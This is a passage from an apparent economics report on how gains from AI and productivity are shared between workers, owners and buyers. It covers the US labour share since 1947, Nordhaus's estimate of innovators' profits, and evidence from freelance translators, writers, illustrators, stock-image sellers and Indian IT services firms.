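Experience with computers may also be a poor guide to which tasks AI will automate. Computers mostly automated routine work, and Autor and Thompson find that 77 percent of the tasks added to jobs between 1977 and 2018 were abstract, involving analysis, judgement or communication. Generative AI can already do some of that abstract work, so it could take over the expert tasks that gave accounting clerks their advantage.

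Autor and Thompson also discuss a 2025 model by Hampole and colleagues, in which workers can shift their time from tasks that AI does to tasks that it does not. Pay then depends on how unevenly AI affects the tasks within a job, even if the tasks it takes are no easier than the rest. This model differs most from Autor and Thompson's own for jobs in which AI takes a few difficult tasks and leaves plenty of simple ones. Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower pay in these jobs, while in Hampole and colleagues' model workers may make up some or all of the loss by doing more of the remaining work.

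A 2026 study by Autor and three co-authors, summarised in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, finds that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people have the expertise for them. Factory construction during the Second World War, for example, seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid jobs that required more expertise. The premium lasts only while the expertise is scarce, and AI systems that learn new tasks quickly could shorten that time.

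## Who received productivity gains in the United States since 1948

The records on operators and clerks cover jobs and pay but hardly any prices or profits, so they don't show who received most of the savings. National statistics cover all four. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated that producers kept only about 2 percent of the value of new technology in the second half of the twentieth century. Workers' share of US business income has fallen since about 2000, and in the third quarter of 2026 it reached 53.0 percent, the lowest on record. These two findings can both be true because they measure different things and mostly cover different years.

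### What innovators kept

Nordhaus published his estimate in a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summarises the paper for general readers in *Who Gains from Innovation?* Companies do not report Schumpeterian profits, the excess profits they earn from innovation, as a separate item, so Nordhaus had to infer them. If innovators kept most of the savings from their innovations, profit margins would widen after years of fast productivity growth and narrow after years of slow growth. He compared profits and productivity in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found that profits responded only weakly to productivity growth.

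From this, Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7 percent of a new technology's value at first, and judged that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals copy the idea or find a better one. If an invention permanently saves the economy $100 a year, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $2.87 in the fifth and 94 cents in the tenth. Over the invention's whole life, he put the innovator's share at 2.2 percent.

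The innovator's exact share depends on the discount rate, which is how much one marks down future gains each year, because the innovator earns early and everyone else benefits for much longer. In this example the share is 2.2 percent at a discount rate of 9 percent and 1.4 percent at 5 percent. It also depends on how fast profits are assumed to fade, but that assumption would have to be very wrong to overturn the conclusion. If innovators kept 14 percent of the gains at first and that share fell by only 10 percent a year, their overall share at the higher discount rate would still be about 7 percent.

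Nordhaus's 7 percent estimate is uncertain because profits and productivity both tend to recover after recessions, for reasons unrelated to invention. His method also relies on changes in margins, so it could miss companies with consistently high margins. Founders and engineers take some of their reward as pay, which does not appear in profits. On the other hand, official productivity figures miss much of the value of new products, so the total gain was probably larger than he assumed and the innovators' share smaller.

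*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), a revised version with estimates for major industries, again concluded that producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the gains. The alchemist in the title expects to get rich by making gold and forgets that plentiful gold would be cheap. According to the NBER summary, investors in the internet bubble of the late 1990s may have made a similar mistake. But the data stop in 2001, when the labour share began its long fall and before today's largest technology companies reached anything like their present size.

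### The labour share since 1947

The most quoted US measure of the labour share is the pay and benefits of people working in businesses outside farming, as a percentage of the value those businesses produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the share as 53.0 percent, in a series that starts in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

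| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| 1990s, average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2020 to early 2026, average | 55.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 53.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The averages are from *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026), an article for the data company S&P Global, and the figure for 2000 is from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The figure for 2025 is derived from the bureau's annual series, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), in which the share fell 1.6 percent over the next year. The most recent figures are provisional. The bureau first reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, but it revised its data in the autumn, and the record low is now the third quarter's 53.0 percent. Changes of a few tenths of a point between quarters therefore mean little, unlike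 the fall of 11 points since 2000.

News reports also quote a lower figure for workers' share of income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures, and notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. This measure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, but leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes those earnings by assuming that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees.

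In the newsletter post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, an economist who worked in the Biden administration, calculates the change in the labour share as growth in hourly pay minus inflation and productivity growth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay including benefits rose 4.5 percent, productivity rose 2.1 percent and the labour share fell 1.6 percent, which implies that the prices of what businesses produced rose about 4.0 percent. The product wage, which is hourly pay adjusted for those prices, therefore rose only about 0.5 percent. The real wage, which is adjusted for consumer prices instead, rose 1.0 percent because consumer prices rose less than businesses' own prices.

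### Why the share fell

Economists agree that the labour share has fallen but disagree about why. One explanation is automation. *On the welfare implications of automation* finds that the growing share of income earned by information and communication technology accounts for half of the decline. The share going to routine work fell sharply, while the share going to other work rose somewhat. Computers therefore shifted more income between groups of workers than from workers to owners. However, this is an accounting result, and the rise in technology's share and the fall in labour's share could have had a common cause.

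A second explanation is the growth of dominant firms, often called superstar firms. Suppose a large retailer pays its staff 40 percent of the value it produces, while its smaller rivals pay theirs 70 percent. If the large firm grows from a fifth of the industry to half, the industry's labour share drops from 64 to 55 percent, even though no firm has changed the share it pays. Buyers gain if the large firm grew by charging less, and lose if it later uses its position to charge more. The labour share falls in both cases, so its fall doesn't show whether buyers gained or lost.

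The two explanations overlap. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023) point out in *Not a Typical Firm* that automating a task has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales. Large firms therefore automate first as machines become cheaper, while the typical firm still relies mostly on people.

Part of the fall in the labour share also comes from business owners reporting income from their work as profit. A surgeon who owns her clinic and earns $500,000 can take it all as salary, or take $200,000 as salary and $300,000 as profit. The second choice lowers measured labour income by $300,000, although she does the same work for the same money. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made this more attractive by favouring pass-through firms, whose profits go directly onto the owners' personal tax returns. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022)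 estimates that the shift to such firms explains a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017.

Most of this relabelled income belongs to people in professional services, finance and health care, largely knowledge workers who own their firms. Some of the apparent loss to labour was therefore a gain for highly paid professionals. Smith and colleagues find that, after this correction, manufacturing and superstar firms explain more of the remaining loss.

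National income statistics include a notional rent that homeowners pay to themselves. This rent contains no wages, so it lowers labour's share when it grows faster than other income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied homes out of its measure of labour's share, so this notional rent cannot explain the fall from 63.9 to 53.0 percent.

Bernstein gives more weight to workers' bargaining power. Before 2000 the labour share usually rose when unemployment was low, because employers had to compete for staff, but in recent years it has fallen despite low unemployment. Weaker unions could explain this, but so could a shift towards large firms with high profit margins.

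Comparisons with other countries count against explaining the fall in labour's share of US income by technology alone. In the data used in Autor and Kausik's paper on automation and wages, labour's share rose slightly on average in ten European countries and Japan between 1995 and 2021, although these countries bought much the same computers and software as the United States. But the evidence is mixed, since the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, whose abstract appears in Jayakumar (2026), in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*, finds declines in other countries too.

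### The fall since the pandemic

In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a June blog post, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked whether the latest decline was new or the kind of fall that usually follows a recession. The labor share was then 1.6 percentage points below its level before the pandemic.

Before 2000, the labour share typically rose during a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, it fell more steeply and never really recovered. It rose sharply in 2020, fell modestly and then levelled off, which looks more like the older pattern. If that pattern holds, the expansion would have to last longer before the share rose again.

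The New York Fed economists also tested whether wages fell as a share of output between 2019 and 2024 because the economy shifted from industries that employ many people, such as health care, towards ones that employ few, such as manufacturing. They separated changes within industries from shifts between them. Changes within industries explained all of the decline, as they had after the two previous recessions. The economists concluded that there is little evidence that this episode will turn out differently from earlier ones.

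This is good evidence that the decline was not unusual, but weaker evidence about its cause. The analysis divides the economy into only 14 sectors, so a shift from small shops to a giant retailer counts as a change within an industry. It also ends in 2024, and the labour share has fallen further since the post appeared. If the share does not recover in the next few years, the decline will no longer resemble the cycles before 2000. Richard Audoly, one of the economists, told Scheid that wages would have to catch up with productivity and inflation for the share to recover.

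### How buyers can gain most while owners' share rises

The market research firm in the opening example shows how the two trends can occur together. Under full competition, buyers received the entire saving, yet the labour share fell from 80 to 58 percent. The labour share can fall because production needs less labour for each dollar of sales, so a fall does not show that owners kept the saving.

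Output per hour in the United States has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so it is now about five and a half times as high. If labour's share of output had stayed near its old level of 63 percent, hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, would also be about five and a half times as high. Because the share has fallen to 53 percent, pay is a little over four and a half times as high. By this estimate, pay in 2026 is about 16 percent lower than it would have been at the old share, but workers still received most of the gains they would have had. Most of them also gained as buyers, since the same households do most of the working and most of the shopping.

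Workers seem to have received a far smaller share of productivity growth since the end of 2019 than over the whole period since 1947. Bernstein quotes the journalist Greg Ip's figures that hourly wages rose 3 percent after inflation from the end of 2019, while profits rose 50 percent. Productivity grew by roughly 15 percent over about the same period. The comparison is not exact because wages do not include benefits.

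Nordhaus's estimate also implies that profits from innovation were too small to explain the fall in the labour share. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, and innovators start with 7 percent of each year's gain and lose a fifth of what remains every year, their excess profits settle at about 0.7 percent of output. The labour share has fallen by roughly 10 percentage points, and for excess profits to reach 10 percent of output, innovators would have to start with the whole gain. Either the lost share went elsewhere, for example to ordinary capital, pay reported as business income or firms with market power, or innovators now keep far more than they did before 2001.

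The second possibility is worth considering because owners seem to be earning more on their capital. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* quotes a note by Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist, who found that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies was high by historical standards in early 2026 and had shifted upwards around the pandemic. If firms had just replaced workers with machines, there would be no obvious reason for each dollar of capital to earn more. High returns are more consistent with scarce capital, as in Allen's account of the British pause, or with weak competition.

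Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, accepts that labor's share of income has fallen but warns that this does not necessarily mean income has moved from workers to owners, because a country can add capital that produces new income without taking any from workers. Who owns the capital still matters, because lower prices benefit everyone who buys the product, whereas profits go to shareholders. Bernstein notes that the poorer half of Americans own hardly any shares.

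### When a smaller share means higher pay

Autor and Kausik go further than Tabarrok, estimating in a January 2026 working paper that the fall in the labour share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. Automation reduces labour's share but raises output per hour, so pay rises if output per hour grows by a larger percentage than the share shrinks. They estimate that when the labour share falls by 1 percent, output per hour rises by about 3.4 percent. If workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60 percent of it, their output would rise to about $103.40 and their share would fall to 59.4 percent, raising their pay from $60 to about $61.42 an hour.

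Output can rise this much because rich countries have a lot of capital for each hour of work. Letting machines do more tasks uses that capital more widely and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. But if machines did almost everything, workers would receive a tiny fraction of a large output, and any further fall in that fraction would cut their pay. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy, the workers' share of output at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that workers' actual share is still above that level in all 12 countries they studied.

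In their US data, the labour share fell by an average of about 0.1 percent a year over the 65 years. They estimate that this fall added about 0.24 percentage points to annual wage growth of roughly 1.5 percent. Better technology and more capital account for the rest. In the other 11 countries, labour's share rose slightly, and they estimate that this slowed wage growth by about 6 percent.

The 16 percent figure holds only if labour's share fell because of new technology or more capital in a competitive economy. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if firms gained market power instead, a lower share would reduce wages directly. Relabelling income also lowers the measured share without raising output, as when a surgeon reports her salary as profit. If part of the decline is relabelling and part is market power, as other studies suggest, the true contribution to wages was smaller and could have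 been negative.

The size of the estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The formula for the effect includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which is a few hundred dollars in the United States. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars instead, the logarithm becomes negative, and the simplest version of the formula then implies that a lower labour share reduces pay. The figure of 16 percent is therefore much less secure than the general point that pay can rise while labour's share falls, which is simple arithmetic.

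### How much of the decline AI could explain

Generative AI came too late to explain most of the fall in the labour share. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and the New York Fed's figures imply that it was about 56 percent just before the pandemic. Roughly eight of the eleven percentage points were therefore lost before 2020. Karabarbounis found that in 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year.

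The bureau's annual changes imply that the labour share fell from about 54.5 to 53.0 percent over the two years to the third quarter of 2026. Even if AI had caused all of that fall, it would account for 1.5 of the 11 points, or about a seventh. AI's actual contribution is probably smaller, because inflation and the usual pattern of recoveries also pushed the share down.

Productivity is another reason for caution. If AI were already replacing labour on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as the average since 1947, though faster than the 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

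Others already see AI's influence. Scheid calls technological change, particularly AI, a leading contributor to the decline in labour's share since the pandemic, but offers little evidence beyond economists' opinions. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) describes a falling labour share as the "surefire marker" of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the standard model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1 and labour's share stays constant. The paper argues that if AI can do people's work more easily than earlier machines could, the elasticity will rise above 1, and labour's share will shrink as capital gets cheaper.

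This forecast is plausible, but a falling labour share is weak evidence of AI's effect because the share also fell for two decades without AI. A faster fall in the industries that use AI most would be more convincing. The AI boom could also lower the national labour share before AI replaces many people, because companies that sell chips and computing power make large profits with relatively few employees. Those profits enter the statistics as soon as customers pay for the equipment, whether or not it ever saves them labour.

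## Freelance translators, writers and illustrators

The effects of AI show up sooner among freelancers than in national statistics. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article about a study of the freelance platform Upwork, explains that employment contracts are rigid and that most jobs mix many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Freelancers sell single pieces of work, so a company that decides to write its product descriptions with AI can stop hiring freelancers for them without dismissing anyone.

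Translation, writing and illustration are also the trades in which AI output most resembles what clients buy. Many of these freelancers compete with people in cheaper countries, and few can set their own terms with large clients.

### Post-editing

Translation tools based on neural networks appeared in 2016 and generative AI tools in 2022. Translation agencies, which take orders from companies and pass most of the work to freelancers, now offer much of it as post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation for a lower fee per word.

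For *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators between June 2024 and January 2025 and received 176 valid responses from Belgium and 194 from Switzerland. The table shows average rates in Belgium and, in brackets, the number of translators included in each average.

| Service | Agencies, per word | Agencies, per hour | Direct clients, per word | Direct clients, per hour |
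|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.10 (90) | €35.40 (5) | €0.12 (98) | €60.13 (19) |
| Post-editing | €0.06 (40) | €33.04 (7) | €0.07 (7) | €30.00 (1) |
| Revision | €0.03 (31) | €37.94 (38) | €0.03 (15) | €47.99 (38) |

Suppose a translator who works at 350 words an hour spends ten hours on a 3,500-word text and earns €350 from an agency. If the agency offers the same text for post-editing, she earns €210, so she has to finish in six hours to keep making €35 an hour. If the machine translation is poor and the job takes eight hours, she makes only about €26 an hour. The word rates don't include the discounts that agencies often take for passages similar to earlier translations. Agencies applied such discounts in 81 percent of the post-editing arrangements that Belgian translators described.

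An hourly rate moves the risk of bad machine output to the client. Most of the Belgian translators thought this was the most suitable way to charge for post-editing, but agencies usually paid them by the word. The few agencies that paid by the hour offered about the same for translation and post-editing. This suggests the lower word rate mainly reflects the time agencies expect the machine to save, not a lower value placed on the translator's skill. But only a dozen translators reported those hourly rates, so the evidence is weak.

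Swiss translators did better than Belgian ones, probably because more of them work without an agency. Of those who offer post-editing, 60 percent do it for direct clients, compared with 16 percent in Belgium. Swiss direct clients paid an average of €99 an hour for post-editing, slightly more than for revision, while the six translators who reported hourly rates from Swiss agencies averaged €53. In Switzerland, 60 percent of respondents were satisfied with their income and 27 percent were dissatisfied, compared with 38 and 49 percent in Belgium.

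### Whether translators' rates are falling

Girletti and Lefer carried out a single survey, so their figures show that post-editing pays less per word than translation but not how either rate has changed. The European Language Industry Survey gives a better idea of the trend because it runs every year. Girletti and Lefer report that its 2024 edition, with answers from 919 freelancers in 49 countries, was the first to record an overall decline in both work and prices. Of the 654 freelancers in 42 countries who answered in 2025, only 57 percent said they earned enough from freelancing, and 23 percent were considering leaving the profession.

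In the 2026 edition of a survey reported by Lara Translate, a company that sells machine translation, 41 percent of freelance translators saw a financially sustainable future, compared with 64 percent three years earlier. These figures describe confidence rather than income.

The people who answer may also change from year to year. *Where Did the LSCs Go?* (2025), an article by ELIA, an association of language companies, reports that 257 agencies responded in 2024 and 179 in 2025. The survey understates the decline if struggling businesses stopped answering, and overstates it if worried ones were keener to answer.

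A 2024 survey by the European Language Council had more positive results. About 70 percent of its 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and 35.5 percent reported less work. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because an unchanged rate is a cut in real pay when consumer prices rise. Even so, it is hard to say how far rates have fallen before adjusting for inflation.

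*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Of about 2,750 people invited, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 completed it. Many reported losing work to AI, and more agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were thinking of it and 17.8 percent were undecided.

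Nearly half of those who said how long they had worked had more than 20 years of experience, so some may have been close to retirement anyway. But that experience should also make them better placed than beginners, who need someone to train them. Of the 48 translators able to supervise students, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing at all.

### Google Translate and translators' jobs

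Surveys of working translators miss those who have already left. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes avoided this problem by comparing employment across local labour markets in the United States, as VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports. They found that after Google launched a mobile app for Google Translate, translator employment declined in areas where more people used it. They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general, including in sales and administrative jobs that required a second language.

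This is more convincing than a national comparison before and after the launch, because a recession would affect areas with both high and low use of Google Translate. But areas where many people use it may differ in other ways, such as how many immigrants live there. Translators also work for clients elsewhere. If a company in Ohio stopped hiring a translator in Florida, the job loss would be counted in Florida rather than Ohio, and the study would probably understate the effect.

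The app is free, so people who used it instead of paying a translator kept the whole saving. Many other users had never paid for a translation, and figures for translators' lost income don't include what these users gained.

### Who receives the saving on translation

When an agency switches to post-editing, it can pass on the saving or keep it. Suppose it charges clients €0.20 a word and pays the translator €0.10, then cuts the translator's fee to €0.06 for post-editing that takes 40 percent less time. Clients would have to order two-thirds more text for translators' total hours to stay the same. If the agency passes on the whole €0.04, its price falls by 20 percent, and the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.3 to keep hours the same. If the agency keeps the €0.04, clients have no reason to order more, and translators lose 40 percent of their hours.

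Girletti and Lefer asked what translators receive, not what agencies charge, and no published figures seem to compare the two for the same job. The only evidence on who keeps the saving is therefore indirect. Half of the agencies in the 2025 European survey said AI had directly hurt their business, because clients were outsourcing less or pushing down the price of post-editing. Agencies that kept most of the saving would have less reason to complain, so clients have probably received a good part of it. Companies that translate with AI themselves keep all of it, minus what they spend on software and checking.

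### Jobs on freelance platforms

On platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients post jobs and freelancers bid, which gives researchers a daily record of demand. Two groups of economists compared postings for jobs that AI could do with postings for jobs that it could not, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A general slump on the platform would reduce both, so they could attribute the difference to AI. Their findings are early because the data end in 2023.

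Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to jobs with more manual work, such as data entry and video editing. Postings for image work fell 17 percent after the release of image generators. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million postings into 116 groups of skills. They judged that in 12 groups a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. Postings in those 12 fell 25 percent relative to groups that AI barely affected. The table gives results by type of work, including some from a 2024 draft of *Who is AI replacing?*

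| Type of work | Demirci and colleagues | Teutloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "About us" pages | – | −59% |
| Writing about property | – | −52% |
| Writing in general | −30% | – |
| Translation, western European languages | – | −23% |
| Software, websites and apps | −21% | – |
| Graphic design | −18% | – |
| 3D modelling | −16% | – |
| Machine learning | – | +24% |
| AI chatbots | – | +179% |

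These changes are relative to other work. In absolute terms, postings in Teutloff and colleagues' 12 replaceable groups fell by only 7 percent, while demand for other work grew. The loss was greatest for jobs lasting up to three weeks. Teutloff and colleagues counted graphic design among the unaffected skills because the first version of ChatGPT could not make pictures. If image generators were already reducing demand for designers, as Demirci and colleagues found, Teutloff and colleagues' estimate is too low.

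According to the economist Fabian Stephany's article *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026), freelancers with interchangeable skills have struggled, while those with complex expertise have used AI to add to it. An "About us" page is an example of interchangeable work, because a client can describe it in two lines and judge the result at a glance.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by employees of OpenAI and Upwork, shows that demand for writing kept falling after 2023. It compares about 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations but only 1.3 percent of the postings in the first half of 2026. Its share of postings had been about 1.8 percent a year earlier, so it fell by almost a third. The share for art and illustration fell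 by about a tenth and the share for data entry by about a fifth, although Demirci and colleagues had used data entry as an example of work that AI would hardly touch. Video and animation grew to 10 percent of postings.

What people do with ChatGPT only partly matches what they stop buying. In 20 of the 63 kinds of work that Chin and colleagues compared, demand moved in the opposite direction from what ChatGPT use would suggest. For instance, some activities that are common in ChatGPT gained share on Upwork.

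### Freelancers' prices and earnings

The evidence on prices is much weaker than the evidence on jobs. *Who is AI replacing?* reports that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and offered higher pay, but this does not mean that clients paid more for the same work. Suppose a platform has 60 simple jobs at $50 and 40 complex ones at $200, and half of the simple jobs disappear. The average job now pays about $136 instead of $110, though no client has raised a price, and total spending has fallen from $11,000 to $9,500. More freelancers also compete for each remaining job.

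Chin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, also described in the Brookings article, which found that both employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the categories most exposed to AI. Findings differ on why translators' earnings fell. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that their earnings on online platforms fell without significant price changes, so they lost income mainly by getting less work. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study by Qiao and colleagues that found both fewer opportunities and lower pay.

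Chin and colleagues found that Upwork postings that involve AI offer only 1.5 percent more per hour than others of the same type, but that these contracts use about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Fixed budgets are 52 percent higher, probably because the projects are larger. These figures compare two kinds of work at the same time, so they don't show that a copywriter who lost clients found a better job. Yiu and colleagues, cited by Chin and colleagues, found that freelancers exposed to AI move towards higher-value contracts, but that specialised experience can make it hard to change field.

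Freelancers who use AI may keep the gains from faster work only for a while. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that most used generative AI and that most of those users expected it to shrink their market. A designer who finishes a three-hour job in one hour at the old price triples her hourly pay, but a client who uses the same tool knows how long the job takes. According to the study, clients then base the price on the faster time. Freelancers can lose their higher pay this way even without new competitors, whereas handloom weavers lost theirs because newcomers entered the trade.

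### What clients save by using AI

Many firms have stopped buying from freelance marketplaces. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company that employs Stevens. More than half of the firms that bought from these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, spent nothing there three years later. Over roughly the same period, spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85 percent of all the spending he tracked.

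Firms that had relied most on freelance marketplaces spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. If AI really did the same work, clients kept 70 to 97 cents of each dollar that freelancers lost, and AI developers received the rest.

The 3-cent figure is probably too low. Stevens chose the heaviest users by their spending in a single quarter, and some must have been in the middle of an unusually large project. Their spending would have fallen afterwards even without AI, which makes the AI bill look too small relative to the saving. He acknowledges that these firms' spending was already unusual before ChatGPT. His figures also leave out the time employees spend on prompting and checking, AI tools from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and any engineers hired to run the systems.

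Even so, the businesses that used to buy simple writing and design clearly get a large part of the saving. It is unknown whether their customers pay less as a result, since a company rarely changes its prices because its website text became cheaper.

### A marketplace that admitted AI images

Stock-image marketplaces sell ready-made pictures, mostly to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 one of the largest began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but it still banned AI-generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each of 1,841 search terms, such as "tennis ball", as a market. They compared the markets open to AI images with the 395 for brand names, where the ban applied. Their data cover about 3.3 million images.

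Their revised estimates appear in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), the notice for a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026.

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of human-made images | −23% | −29% |
| Sales of all images | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | "fall substantially" | −28% |
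| Average image quality | +2% | +10% |

The size of the effects is uncertain, since the estimates differ between versions, but the direction is the same in all of them. The sales figures are also approximate, because the researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how often. The quality score is a prediction of sales based on the image's appearance.

The marketplace charged the same price for every image and did not change its pricing when it let AI images in. Sellers receive 33 percent. If a subscription costs $30 a month and covers ten images, each image brings in $3, of which the seller gets $1 and the marketplace $2. Applying the 2026 estimates to a market that used to sell 100 images gives a rough idea of who gained:

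| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Images sold | 100 | 182 |
| of which human-made | 100 | 72 |
| Buyers pay | $300 | $546 |
| Marketplace receives | $200 | $364 |
| Sellers of human-made images receive | $100 | $72 |
| Sellers of AI images receive | – | $110 |

The marketplace gained most, provided the extra sales came from new or larger subscriptions. If subscribers only used up images they had already paid for, the marketplace would owe sellers more without earning more. Sellers of human-made images together lost 28 percent of their income, but about 29 percent of them stopped selling, so those who stayed earned about as much as before on average.

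Sellers who use AI make images far more cheaply, but they probably kept little of the saving as excess profit. When the price cannot fall, low costs attract more sellers, which makes each image less likely to sell. In the 2026 estimates, the number of new images rose much faster than sales, so much of the saving went into making images that nobody bought.

Buyers got no price cut, so they gained only from having more and better images to choose from. Goldberg and Lam did not estimate the consumer surplus. The 2026 version of their paper suggests the surplus may be smaller than the number of images implies, because AI images cluster in a narrow range of styles and subjects, while human artists have moved into niches.

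In the 2025 version of their paper, Goldberg and Lam found that human artists fared better in markets for pictures of people. Such pictures require a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated face. Goldberg and Lam thought buyers were unlikely to leave the marketplace and generate images themselves, because they pay partly for clear copyright.

### Illustration to order

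An early study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, 2023), examined a Chinese platform where customers commission artwork and artists set their own prices. After generative AI arrived, average prices fell while orders and total revenue rose. Demand must therefore have been elastic, as it was for cotton cloth in the early years of mechanisation. The new orders came mainly from individuals with simple needs, and existing artists benefited more than newcomers who used AI.

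This rise in orders seems to contradict the 18 percent fall in graphic design postings that Demirci and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that individuals who had never commissioned a picture began to do so once it was cheap, while businesses that already bought graphics started making their own. Another is that customers in 2023 still needed an artist to get a usable picture from an image generator, but may have needed artists less as the tools improved. The first-year rise in orders is therefore weak evidence of whether artists on such platforms are better off now.

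### The premium for human-made work

Some buyers pay more for work because a person made it. McGurk and Khachaturov review several experiments in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026). In one, people valued the same picture more highly when its label named a human author. In another, Mandel and Imas ran auctions in which bidders did best by stating what a work was worth to them. People bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even a little AI involvement lowered their bids a lot.

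McGurk and Khachaturov expect this premium to grow as AI output becomes common, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet documented it systematically across a whole market. The stock-image marketplace comes close to testing it. AI images were labelled, buyers could filter them out, and human-made images cost the same. By the 2026 estimates, about 60 percent of sales still went to AI images. This is partly because buyers had many more AI images to choose from, but few of them can have cared strongly about who made a picture they needed for something like a news article.

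Buyers may also pay for a person who takes responsibility for the result, as they do with doctors and lawyers. Quebec's certified translators have a protected title, which should help them charge for taking that responsibility. But in Bowker and Rodrigues's survey, 171 of the 186 people who described their background were certified translators, and reports of lost work were still common.

Buyers also have no reason to pay a premium for handmade pictures if anyone can call an AI-generated one handmade. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, therefore argues that credible evidence of a work's origin matters economically as well as culturally. The stock-image marketplace enforced its labels by suspending the accounts of sellers who lied, but an illustrator selling from her own website cannot do this to her competitors.

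Even with reliable labels, the premium for human-made work may help only a few people. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that industrialisation did not generally create such a premium for skilled artisans. They think AI may be different because buyers of art and writing care who the author is, but they accept that human-made work could sell for a high price and still provide a living for few people.

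## Software outsourcing, law and consulting fees

Large firms that sell knowledge work can bargain harder than freelancers, but their customers are banks, manufacturers and utilities with departments that negotiate prices. These clients know that AI speeds up much of the work, and they want to pay less. Indian software companies appear to have passed most of their savings on to clients so far. Over the same few years, the largest American law firms have raised their hourly rates by about a third.

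### Billing by staff time

Indian IT services companies write and maintain software and run computer systems for foreign clients. The largest include Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, a Reuters article from August 2026, puts the industry's revenue at $315 billion a year. Clients in the United States and Europe provide 80 to 90 percent of it, according to the rating agency ICRA's *Navigating a low growth cycle amid GenAI driven uncertainties* (2026).

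For about thirty years these firms made their money from the gap between Western and Indian wages. Kashish, who collects executives' statements for the newsletter Plotlines, describes the usual arrangement. Work that costs $150 an hour in New York goes to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and the firm grows by adding engineers. Because the client pays for the engineers' time, the firm bills less when the work takes fewer hours.

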